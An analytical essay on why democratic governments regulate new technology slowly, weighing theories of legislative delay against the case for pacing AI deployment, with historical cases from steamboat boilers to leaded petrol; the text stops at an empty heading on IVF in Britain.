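# Why democratic governments react slowly to technology, and whether pacing AI deployment can help

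## The claim that technology outpaces democratic government

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. For about a century, sociologists and lawyers have made versions of this claim about factories, cars, computers and in vitro fertilisation, and it is now common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). A democratic government usually responds to a new technology by passing a statute, which requires a legislature that understands the problem, a majority that agrees on a remedy, and an agency or court to apply it. A company can release a new AI model in much less time. Some people conclude that companies should deploy large AI systems more slowly and in stages, so that voters and officials can see what the systems do before setting the rules. Others think that the delay would do more harm than good, or that making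 government faster would be a better remedy.

Development is the building and training of an AI system. Deployment is putting it into use, whether inside the company that made it or among outside users, and diffusion is its later spread through firms, households and public bodies. Law can lag behind any of these, so a figure for "regulatory lag" means little unless its author states the starting point, such as the first significant use or the first evidence of harm.

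### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, with the evidence that could test each, the case for slowing AI runs as follows.

1. Societies learn a technology's effects slowly. Historical cases and adoption statistics can test this, if they date both the technology's wide use and the first reliable knowledge of what it did.
2. Democracies legislate slowly. Timed records of lawmaking can test this. Political theory can explain a delay but cannot measure one.
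3. AI changes quickly. Measurements of what new models can do bear on this, and so do measurements of how fast people take them up. The two need not agree.
4. Some of the effects are hard to reverse. The useful evidence here is cases in which a government tried to withdraw or reshape a technology already in wide use. Economic models mostly assume irreversibility and work out how much caution it would justify.
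5. Therefore companies should slow deployment to a pace at which the public and its institutions can scrutinise it.

The conclusion depends on three assumptions beyond the four premises above. The first is that somebody will use the time gained, though a legislature that is deadlocked this year may be just as deadlocked next year, even with better evidence. The second is that the harm avoided outweighs what is lost by delaying the benefits. The third is that slowing is possible when rivals, at home or abroad, may carry on. Studies of staged approval in medicine and farming are relevant to these assumptions, as is the record of AI companies' own releases. Surveys and citizens' panels can show what the public wants, but not whether it would work.

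### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea an early name, cultural lag, in 1922. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* summarises his argument that interdependent parts of a culture change at unequal rates, causing "maladjustment" until the slower part adapts. Howard Community College's *Sources of Social Change* retells one of his examples, the American factory after the Civil War. Machines made work far more dangerous, but injured workers could not get adequate compensation because negligence law let them sue only the individual at fault. Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884, so ignorance of the remedy does not explain the American delay.

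Ogburn also recognized that the lag would be hard to measure. Industry grew gradually, so no particular day marks when accidents became common enough to make the old law unfit. Later writers have not always heeded his warning that failure to adopt a reform does not prove a lag, since the reform may be a bad one.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the lag as a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, when a ride-hailing app had a few hundred drivers in a city, the council could have banned it easily, but with little idea of how the app would affect traffic or taxi drivers' incomes. Once the app had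 a large following, the council would know much more, but a ban would anger many voters. Some firms plan for this. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* describes companies that grow quickly in legally doubtful markets and then turn their users into a lobby, a strategy nicknamed "Travis's law" after Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick.

Collingridge had little faith in prediction. His own advice on the dilemma was to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes show up quickly and take little to undo, rather than simply to wait. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options alive. Genus and Stirling report that he preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. On this view slowness has no value of its own, because a slow rollout can still be impossible to reverse and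 a fast one may be easy to reverse.

A 2011 book by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and colleagues did much to popularise the phrase "pacing problem". Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) describes the problem as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. He gives the example of nanotechnology, which the United States still had no specific binding law to govern in 2021, about fifteen years after he took part in discussions where people insisted that only binding law would do. This shows that a law was missing, but not that anyone was harmed as a result. Marchant proposes using soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and private standards that courts cannot directly enforce. Soft law is quicker, but he reports that about two-thirds of the 634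 soft-law programmes on AI that he and a colleague collected had no public mechanism for ensuring they did what they promised.

Not everyone regards the lag as a problem. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) reports that he was generally cheerful about this gap because it gives innovators room to work. Margan takes a middle position, arguing that regulators often wait on purpose to see whether a technology survives and to avoid stifling it with a premature rule. He reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is inordinate and unreasonable, though most of the dispute is over who decides what is unreasonable.

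### A current statement: Amodei's essay of June 2026

Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts all of the premises above. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so the rules he is asking for would bind his own company and its competitors.

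Amodei nevertheless backed only modest laws at first. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but could not say what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed statute written then would probably have demanded the wrong things. Amodei draws on Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He says that if a company is given a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little will probably take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks will turn out to be missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. So Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.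 Evidence from those disclosures could then guide stricter laws.

He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities he takes as proof that the danger has arrived. He now wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds.

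Testing models before release is a narrower measure than slowing deployment to the speed of public understanding, because a model that passed its tests could go to everyone the next day. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they cannot find out there what five years of daily use will do to schools or entry-level jobs. Societies learn about effects of that sort slowly. Amodei addresses employment separately, through measures such as wage insurance and tax incentives for firms that keep their staff, which he hopes would slow job losses and allow more time to respond.

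He has the opposite worry about medicine. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration or the European Medicines Agency, partly because both agencies assume that most candidates will fail. If AI sends them many more candidates, and better ones, he expects a backlog. He wants the agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept, for example, AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. Wanting stricter review of AI models is compatible with wanting faster review of the drugs they help design. But the AI regulator he proposes could develop the same problem as the drug agencies and keep requiring its original tests long after the reasons for them had gone.

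### What can be paced, and by whom

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast a technology is developed, released or scaled up. People who argue about "slowing AI" often mean different stages, and a limit on one stage may not slow the others.

| Stage | What a limit there does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Delays the arrival of a more capable model | Existing models go on spreading |
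| Internal use | Keeps a new model from doing work inside its developer, including work on its successor | Outsiders can hardly check compliance without access |
| Public release | Holds a finished model back, or gives it to a few users first | Use inside the company continues |
| Scaling up | Caps the number of users, tasks or sectors after release | The next model may be far more capable |

Release matters most for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so a company cannot withdraw downloaded copies the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

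A single company can start pacing itself immediately and stop just as quickly. Agreements bind more parties but are harder to reach. Rival companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, and in *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan objects that Amodei has since asked for an exemption to allow such agreements. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes a trade in which the United States would open the world supply of computer chips to China and both countries would limit the pace of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The proposal concedes that China might then catch up or even take the lead.

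Law is the strongest instrument for pacing AI deployment. One US bill, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information on their most capable models before deployment. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile account in the libertarian magazine Reason, adds that the department could nationalise a technology it judged too dangerous. But a pacing law must pass the same legislature whose slowness is a premise of the argument for pacing, so until then any pacing depends on companies or on agreements.

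### The objection from existing law

In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses (2003) argues that all conduct is subject to law, whatever tools people use. Killing is murder with bare hands or with a new device, and drivers of the latest car must obey the old rules of the road. She rejects the assumption, behind much talk of a gap, that a technology without its own statute has no law at all. In her view, most new technologies require no change in the law.

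The objection returned to American politics in September 2026. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (*The American Prospect*), asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, points out that product liability covers defective or dangerous goods, tort law forbids negligence and recklessness, and consumer protection law can apply to a business that injures people by failing to take adequate precautions. Plaintiffs have brought such cases against AI companies, and several judges have found them viable at the initial stage. Zephyr Teachout, in *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), suspects that AI companies want special rules because those rules would free them from general law.

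Writers who want less regulation make the same point for a different purpose. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues for applying current law to AI rather than creating separate liability rules. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), holds that the common law's general-purpose tools are the most powerful available, and that special statutes entrench incumbents and become brittle. Khan wants vigorous enforcement now and new statutes later, whereas Dickinson thinks law must not chase technology, however fast it moves.

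Bennett Moses's later paper *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds: a new activity may need a special law, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, the rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for the rule may have disappeared. Courts can settle some of these problems. In 1955, for example, an English court ruled that accepting a contract by telex was more like a telephone call than a letter, which clarified the law. But courts must wait for a case to be brought, and they cannot set up a programme of testing before release.

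Khan accepts much of this. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she agreed that litigation could take a long time, though she hoped that injunctions would bring quicker answers. She also called for a broader regime with mandatory testing, as for drugs, and supervision, as for banks. According to The Fulcrum, courts exist to remedy past harms and Congress to prevent future ones. Not everyone is satisfied with the existing remedies, either. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat released a draft bill on 7 October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

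Liability works best when the victim is identifiable, the cause is traceable and the defendant can pay. Defamation by a chatbot meets these conditions, so counting the years until Congress passes an AI statute would exaggerate the gap in the victim's protection. Liability works less well for a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate, or a harm spread so thinly that nobody sues. For those harms, the years until government adopts a preventive rule are a fair measure of the lag.

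## Theories of why democratic institutions take time

Preventive rules have to come from a legislature or from an agency using powers a legislature gave it. Political scientists and legal theorists have several explanations for why both are slow. The differences between these explanations matter for AI because slowing deployment would ease some causes of delay but not others.

### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law can change. In Greece the parliament can change a law alone, while in the United States the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) uses the idea to compare presidential and parliamentary systems by how easily each can change a policy.

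In a hypothetical case, the only issue is how strictly new AI models must be tested, on a scale from 0 (no testing) to 10 (a licence for every model). Current law is at 2. Each player has a favourite point on the scale and prefers any law that is closer to that point than current law is. If the current law is q, a player with favourite point p accepts any law x for which |x − p| < |q − p|.

| Player added | Favourite point | Laws the player prefers to the current one | Laws that can still pass |
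|---|---|---|---|
| House | 6 | Between 2 and 10 | Between 2 and 10 |
| Senate | 5 | Between 2 and 8 | Between 2 and 8 |
| President | 3 | Between 2 and 4 | Between 2 and 4 |

Tsebelis calls the laws that can beat the status quo its "winset". When every player has to agree, the winset is the overlap of the ranges they accept. Adding another player's range can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. If the president's favourite point were 1, he would accept only laws between 0 and 2, and nothing could pass, even though both chambers want much stricter testing.

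An extra player does not always make change harder. Someone whose favourite point is 4 would accept anything from 2 to 6, which includes everything the other three could agree on. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) says the others "absorb" such a player. His example is France, where a president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority adds no obstacle. But when the right held parliament under the Socialist president François Mitterrand, he refused to sign its ordinances, so it had to pass them as ordinary laws. The distance between players therefore matters as well as their number. Division inside a chamber can make change easier, because when members' views are scattered, more combinations of them can form a majority.

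Tsebelis's best example of speed is the Single European Act of 1987. Before it, any government could in practice block a decision in the Council of Ministers. Afterwards a qualified majority was enough, hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. But governments that agree to give up their vetoes probably want the laws they expect to result, so the new voting rule may not fully explain the speed.

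The theory predicts whether a law can pass but not when it will pass. It also gives no reason to prefer fast systems, since a country that can adopt a good rule quickly can repeal it just as quickly.

### Limited attention

A legislature can deal seriously with only a few subjects at a time. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, base their account of policymaking on this limit. Reports of a problem pile up while committees and party leaders are busy with other subjects. When a disaster or scandal puts the problem at the top of the agenda, politicians take in years of neglected evidence at once and make a large change. The theory therefore predicts long periods of little policy change, with occasional periods of rapid change.

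Most of the evidence comes from budgets. If governments responded to each problem in proportion to its size, yearly changes in spending should form a bell curve, since each change would be the sum of thousands of separate influences. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* describes Jones and Baumgartner's test of this, which used about 60 categories of US federal spending over 50 years, adjusted for inflation. Compared with a bell curve, the data had more tiny changes and more very large ones, but fewer moderate ones. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found similar patterns in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. They also found that resistance to change was stronger at stages closer to the final decision.

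This is good evidence that governments do not respond smoothly, but weaker evidence about why. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, argue that earlier studies did not separate two possible causes. One is friction, in which pressure builds behind a barrier until the barrier gives way. The other is cascading, in which politicians copy one another until they are all talking about the same thing. Veto players are a source of friction, so the budget data fit Tsebelis's theory too. The pattern is not limited to democracies. Weible, in *Policy Dynamics*, reports it in about two dozen countries besides the United States, including China.

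The two causes would lead to different kinds of AI law. A law that follows years of friction may be overdue and address real harm that has accumulated. In a cascade, politicians mainly react to each other, so the law they pass may have little to do with the size of the problem.

### What firms know and what they stand to lose

Legislators also have to understand a product before they can regulate it. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, written for the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, argues that policymakers rarely have the technical skills for AI and come to depend on the industry. Meanwhile, companies write their own principles, and a government that needs a rule may turn those principles into law. If she is right, the eventual law should come late and resemble the industry's own code. Legislatures with good technical staff should also act sooner than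 those without, though Wong does not compare the two.

Governments can learn some things about AI faster than others. A company may know how its model performed on a test for dangerous capabilities when the government does not, and a disclosure law of the kind Amodei supported can fix that quickly. Such a law cannot provide information the company also lacks, such as the model's long-term effects on schools and jobs.

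The economist Mancur Olson offered a different explanation, based on who has a reason to organise. Suppose a rule would cost ten firms $100 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion, so the rule looks worthwhile. Yet each firm has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to defend $20, especially when they would benefit from the rule whether or not they helped defend it. On AI, Wong makes the related point that the largest companies can best afford private research and advocacy.

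This imbalance tends to grow while a product is in use. At launch, a company may have investors and a few enthusiasts, but five years later it has revenue, employees, suppliers, and customers who have arranged their work around the product. Regulation therefore gets harder over time according to the interest explanation, whereas the knowledge explanation implies that it gets easier as evidence comes in. Together, the two explanations give a political version of Collingridge's dilemma.

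But organised interests do not always want delay. An established company may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and a small group of victims can lobby for regulation too. If Olson is right, regulation will be slow where the better-organised side prefers the current law. A lobby that wants to stop a bill needs to win over only one of the veto players described above.

### Procedure and the uses of delay

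Even a legislature that agrees, pays attention and understands the subject has to follow procedure. Committees hold hearings, officials publish drafts and invite comments, economists estimate costs and benefits, and opponents can challenge the result in court. Many of these steps have to happen in order, so they delay uncontroversial rules as well as disputed ones. This helps distinguish the effects of procedure from those of vetoes, which should cause long delays only where veto players disagree. Judicial review complicates the comparison, because an agency that expects a lawsuit will probably gather more evidence before it acts.

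Wong defends this kind of delay, arguing that procedural requirements make lawmakers hear a wide range of views and remain accountable to voters. In her post *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, adds that scrutiny catches mistakes. She writes that false positives from China's Covid-tracking apps trapped millions of people in lockdowns, and that the errors compounded because nobody could effectively challenge them. She contrasts this with the EU's long deliberations over its AI Act, which produced rules on bias and transparency. Two examples cannot show that slow rulemaking is usually better, and a quicker process might also have produced a rule on bias.

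Delay is also meant to protect minorities from a hasty majority. Tsebelis quotes Montesquieu's defence of a second legislative chamber on these grounds, but the minority Montesquieu meant was people distinguished by "birth, wealth or honours". The same veto can protect a persecuted group or a profitable industry, so whether delay is a safeguard or a fault depends on who is using it and what they would otherwise lose.

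Delay can also win consent. People who have had a chance to object may be more willing to obey a rule they dislike, which matters if the rule depends on voluntary compliance. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2017) cites Tocqueville's praise of American democracy as "the slow and quiet action of society upon itself" and suggests that taking part in politics has value even when it slows things down.

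As a rough test, a delay was useful if during it critics found an error, an affected group secured an exemption it needed, or opponents came to accept the result, but not if the bill just waited while the committee handled other business. A long delay usually includes some of each. Tsebelis declines to say how fast a government should be, because people who dislike the current law want a system that can change it and people who like the law want one that can't.

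### Why emergency laws can be fast

Legislatures that take years to respond to a new technology can pass sweeping laws within weeks of a crisis, and an adequate theory should explain both.

Limited attention most directly explains why legislatures usually act slowly but respond quickly to crises, since it predicts long inaction followed by a burst of activity. Lack of expertise is a poor explanation, because legislators usually know less about a sudden crisis than about a problem they have studied for years, yet they act sooner on the crisis. Lack of expertise must therefore delay them mainly when doing nothing seems safe.

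Veto player theory can explain fast laws if a crisis makes the status quo worse. In the earlier example, a president whose favourite point was 1 blocked every change to a law at 2. If developers found a way to build dangerous models that the law does not cover, and the protection it gives in practice fell to 0, the president and both chambers would prefer anything between 0 and 2 to the status quo. They could quickly agree to restore some or all of the lost protection, but they still could not go beyond 2 unless the crisis also changed the president's mind. Tsebelis allows for this when he writes that the relevant comparison is with the "default solution", meaning whatever will happen if nobody agrees.

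Olson's argument is consistent with quick action in a crisis if the crisis makes ordinary people care enough to act, in which case the opportunity for reform would be brief. It is also consistent with a quick law that rescues an organised industry. Procedural delay is consistent with quick action only where the law already provides a shortcut.

No single theory therefore explains both emergency laws and technology statutes well. The most plausible combination is that attention determines when a legislature acts, while vetoes and interests determine how much it can do. But many emergency laws pass quickly because they leave the difficult decisions to somebody else, so the comparison makes them look better than they are. An emergency law can simply authorise a president or governor to do what is necessary, whereas a technology statute may have to define which models need testing, who tests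 them and what counts as failure.

### When urgency moves power to the executive

Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* is mainly about the transfer of power to the executive. Liberal constitutions gave legislatures and courts the job of deliberating and expected the executive to act quickly. He argues that this division favours the executive when society speeds up.

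Governments had long used emergency powers in wars and rebellions, but Scheuerman's earlier article, *The Economic State of Emergency* (2000), finds that they almost never used them to manage an economic crisis before the twentieth century. The practice became common between the world wars. Deadlock can shift power to the executive, as in Germany from 1930 to 1933, when parliament was too divided to make decisions and the government ruled by decree. A legislature may also hand over power willingly, as in the United States in 1933, when a Congress that strongly supported Franklin Roosevelt gave him powers like those he would have had in a war.

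Scheuerman takes part of his diagnosis from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who advised governments that ruled by decree and later praised the Nazis. Schmitt argued that a statute reflects its drafters' experience at the time of writing, so the judges and officials who later apply it are always behind events. Scheuerman accepts that this lag is a problem for law but rejects Schmitt's remedy of merging making the law with applying it. He notes that Schmitt gave no evidence that Hitler had the wisdom for such a task.

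In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), Scheuerman acknowledges that only systematic empirical research could show whether social acceleration really increased executive power. He also questions his own contrast between a fast executive and a slow legislature, because a modern executive is a collection of competing departments that can be slow to do simple things, and legislators no longer spend weeks travelling to meet each other. Van Kersbergen, in *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal at Aarhus University, likewise finds acceleration theory lacking in causal and empirical precision.

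Evidence about how executives use emergency powers is more concrete. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), in the Yale Law Journal, reports that the United States had been in one state of emergency or another for forty years, and argues that gridlock tempts presidents to invent crises. Congress can find it difficult to take the power back. The libertarian Cato Institute describes an emergency declaration by President Trump that the House voted to end by 248 to 181 and the Senate by 53 to 36. Trump vetoed the resolution, and neither majority reached the two-thirds needed to override him. The veto players who slow legislation can therefore also protect changes an executive has already made.

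In *Binding the Bound*, Weiss (2021) surveyed pandemic laws in all fifty American states and found a similar difficulty. Governors made the substantive decisions, and legislatures could only end the whole emergency or let it continue. Weiss proposes a fast-track vote on the measures themselves, so that a governor could act first but the legislature would have to deliberate soon afterwards. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* suggests that executives should not use emergency powers on matters the legislature has had time to consider. By that standard, a sudden AI-enabled cyberattack might justify emergency action, but the gradual effect of AI on employment would not.

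Urgency about AI does not necessarily lead to caution, either. Enow reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered deployment of the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. An executive branch that worries about falling behind a rival may use its ability to act quickly to reduce the time for scrutiny.

### Which causes slower deployment could remove

Slower deployment would give institutions more time before a technology became widespread. How much that helps depends on why they were slow.

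| Cause of delay | What extra time could improve | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Veto players | New evidence might move a player's position | The number of players and their conflicts over values |
| Limited attention | Officials could prepare a bill before a crisis | The crowded agenda |
| Missing expertise | Staff could study systems in limited use | Ignorance of effects that appear only at large scale |
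| Organised interests | Fewer people and firms would depend on the product when the legislature decides | The firms' reasons to lobby, including against the slowdown |
| Required procedure | More of the steps could finish before wide use | The steps themselves |

Pacing deployment is most promising where governments are slow because they lack knowledge, provided that somebody collects it. Waiting does not train a committee's staff, and a system that nobody uses will produce no evidence about how people use it. A limited release with outside access could produce more of that knowledge than keeping the system in a laboratory.

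Whether more testing helps veto players agree depends largely on whether they disagree about facts. Ganghof (2003) points out that veto player arguments take preferences as given and explain only how institutions turn them into policy. The theory therefore allows for evidence changing a president's mind but gives no reason to expect it. Two parties that disagree about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may agree after a good test, but another year of testing will probably not help if they disagree about how much power the federal government should have.

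Extra time could even make the attention problem worse. Legislatures act when a subject becomes urgent, and a slowdown that prevents alarming incidents also removes the usual reason to act. Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, notes that ageing populations and global warming develop over decades, yet governments have found both very hard to deal with. He concludes that there is no necessary relation between how fast a problem develops and how well a state can control it. He also thinks politicians can influence how urgent an issue seems, for example through major speeches and events. If he is right, a leader who draws attention to a slow problem might achieve more than extra time alone.

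Where organised interests slow legislation, the timing of a pause matters more than its length. A pause before a product has many users could let a legislature decide while the product still has few defenders. Once the product is part of daily life, a pause would come too late for that and would give a well-funded lobby more time to influence legislators.

Some delays could also shrink without any change in deployment. Enow suggests that legislators set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. Fewer decisions would then need a bill that passes every veto player. This arrangement would also move power away from elected legislators, so the objections to emergency government would still apply, though less strongly.

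The design of a pause affects who gains from deadlock. If a legal limit on deployment expires on a fixed date, opponents of regulation only have to block a replacement until then, because the default is unrestricted release. If the limit lasts until the legislature lifts it, developers need every veto player to agree to lift it, and deadlock keeps the product restricted even when evidence shows that it is safe.

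## Historical cases and adoption data: do societies need decades?

The argument for pacing assumes that societies take a long time to learn what a technology does. Its proponents usually cite a few famous cases. Some of these involve very long delays, but in others governments made rules before the technology was widely used.

The table gives four dates for each of seven technologies. "Significant use" means regular sale or service to the public. A rule counts as effective if officials could enforce it and it dealt with the main hazard. Deciding this takes some judgement, so the dates in the last column are the easiest to dispute.

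| Technology | First significant use | First credible evidence of harm | First binding rule | First effective rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1807, Fulton's service on the Hudson | 1816, early fatal explosions | 1826, Alabama; 1838, federal | 1852, federal testing and licensing |
| Cars (US) | 1896, the Duryea company's first sales | 1899, first recorded pedestrian death | 1901, Connecticut speed limits | 1966, federal vehicle safety law |
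| Aircraft (US) | 1914, first scheduled airline | 1908, first passenger death | 1911, Connecticut licensing | 1926, federal licensing |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923, first sales | 1924, refinery deaths | 1924, temporary local bans | 1973, federal limits on lead |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1957, Shippingport plant | 1961, three deaths at an army reactor | 1946, government monopoly | 1954, licensing; 1974, separate regulator |
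| IVF (Britain) | 1978, first birth | 1980s, risky multiple pregnancies | 1990, Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act | 1991, licensing begins |
| Social media | 2006, Facebook opens to the public | 2018, UN findings on Myanmar | 2017, German law on illegal posts | Too early to say |

Connecticut limited the speed of cars seven years before Ford began selling the Model T, which brought driving to a mass market. The US also regulated nuclear power before there was an industry. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* explains that the Atomic Energy Act gave the US government a monopoly on fissionable material, which kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress loosened the law in 1954. The essay argues that the secrecy rules cut off legitimate research and gave officials a tool to use against their critics, yet did not stop the Soviet Union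 from building its own bomb within a few years.

### Steamboat boilers

The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how Congress responded, mostly to one disaster at a time. After the Aetna blew up in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, a member of the House introduced a bill to look into outlawing high-pressure boilers, but it did not pass. After about 60 people died on the Helen McGregor near Memphis in 1830, the House told the Treasury to investigate.

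The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. A popular theory was that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team ran experiments, including some that blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But apart from the version in the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The findings reached a wide audience only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

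Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, shortly after a boiler explosion on the Moselle killed 151 people near Cincinnati. The Act required inspectors to examine each boiler twice a year but did not specify what to look for. Inspectors' only pay for the job was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each visit, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

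Some states had acted sooner. Alabama required inspections from 1826, and several others followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state. A federal law could cover travel between states, but according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), Congress's most serious difficulty was doubt about whether the Constitution allowed it to interfere with private property in this way. Owners also opposed regulation, and people still disagreed about what caused the explosions.

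The second law, in 1852, was much stricter. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also license engineers and pilots and order changes at any time. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). The U.S. Congress also denied papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply. This time the government paid for inspections, as western owners had wanted.

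Explosions became rarer after the first effective law, but most of the improvement came before it. The figures that Langlois and colleagues compiled for the western rivers work out at about 4.4 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1825–29, 0.9 in 1847–51 and 0.2 in 1853–60. They attribute the earlier decline to better materials and practice, and perhaps to the trend towards fewer owners per boat, which gave each owner more reason to supervise the crew.

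After allowing for the trend, the age of the boats and crowding, the paper found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act. Its estimate for the 1852 Act implies a rate of explosions about 65% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of that reduction may be due to a new pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened. Owners had widely adopted the pump in the years just before the 1852 Act.

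Travel became safer per mile, but total deaths rose because traffic grew so quickly. The same figures imply about 30 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1825 and about 240 in 1852, when the total distance travelled was roughly forty times greater. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, gives a much higher toll of more than 700 deaths from seven boiler explosions alone in the eight months before the Act, though it may include other waters. Either way, Congress was responding to terrible accidents while the risk to each traveller was falling.

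Cars have a similar history. National Safety Council figures in the same paper show that American road deaths fell from 0.182 per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s to 0.055 in 1967, before the 1966 federal safety law could have had much effect. The rate had almost stopped falling in the last ten of those years, but then halved by 1987. The 1966 law may have contributed to that later fall, but driving licences, traffic lights and other changes had already made roads safer, so it was not the first effective rule.

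### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is probably the best historical case for caution. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill after handling the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned the petrol.

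The next steps looked rather like the staged deployment some people now want for AI. The company that sold the additive suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned there that the danger to the public would come from lead dust in exhaust. He expected the harm to develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. The industry replied that nobody had shown any harm to drivers or pedestrians.

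The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which compared garage workers and drivers exposed to leaded petrol with others who were not. In January 1926, after about seven months, it reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer exposure might still be harmful and that the government should pay for further research. Sales resumed, but the government did not fund the research. For the next four decades, most research on the subject came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist in Cincinnati whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive.

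In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the new Environmental Protection Agency regulate fuel additives, and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps. Manufacturers sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1976 and accepted that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of harm. Over the next four years the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. The final ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

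About half a century passed between Henderson's warning and the federal limits, and health was not the only reason for the change. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which new cars were about to carry, so carmakers also had a reason to want unleaded fuel.

Anyone designing a pause today can learn most from the 1925 pause, which led to a study that could detect acute poisoning but was far too short to detect slow poisoning. The study's reassuring result then helped leaded petrol spread for decades. A longer pause would have helped little unless someone independent measured lead in ordinary people. Once someone did, a federal limit followed within eight years.

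### IVF in Britain

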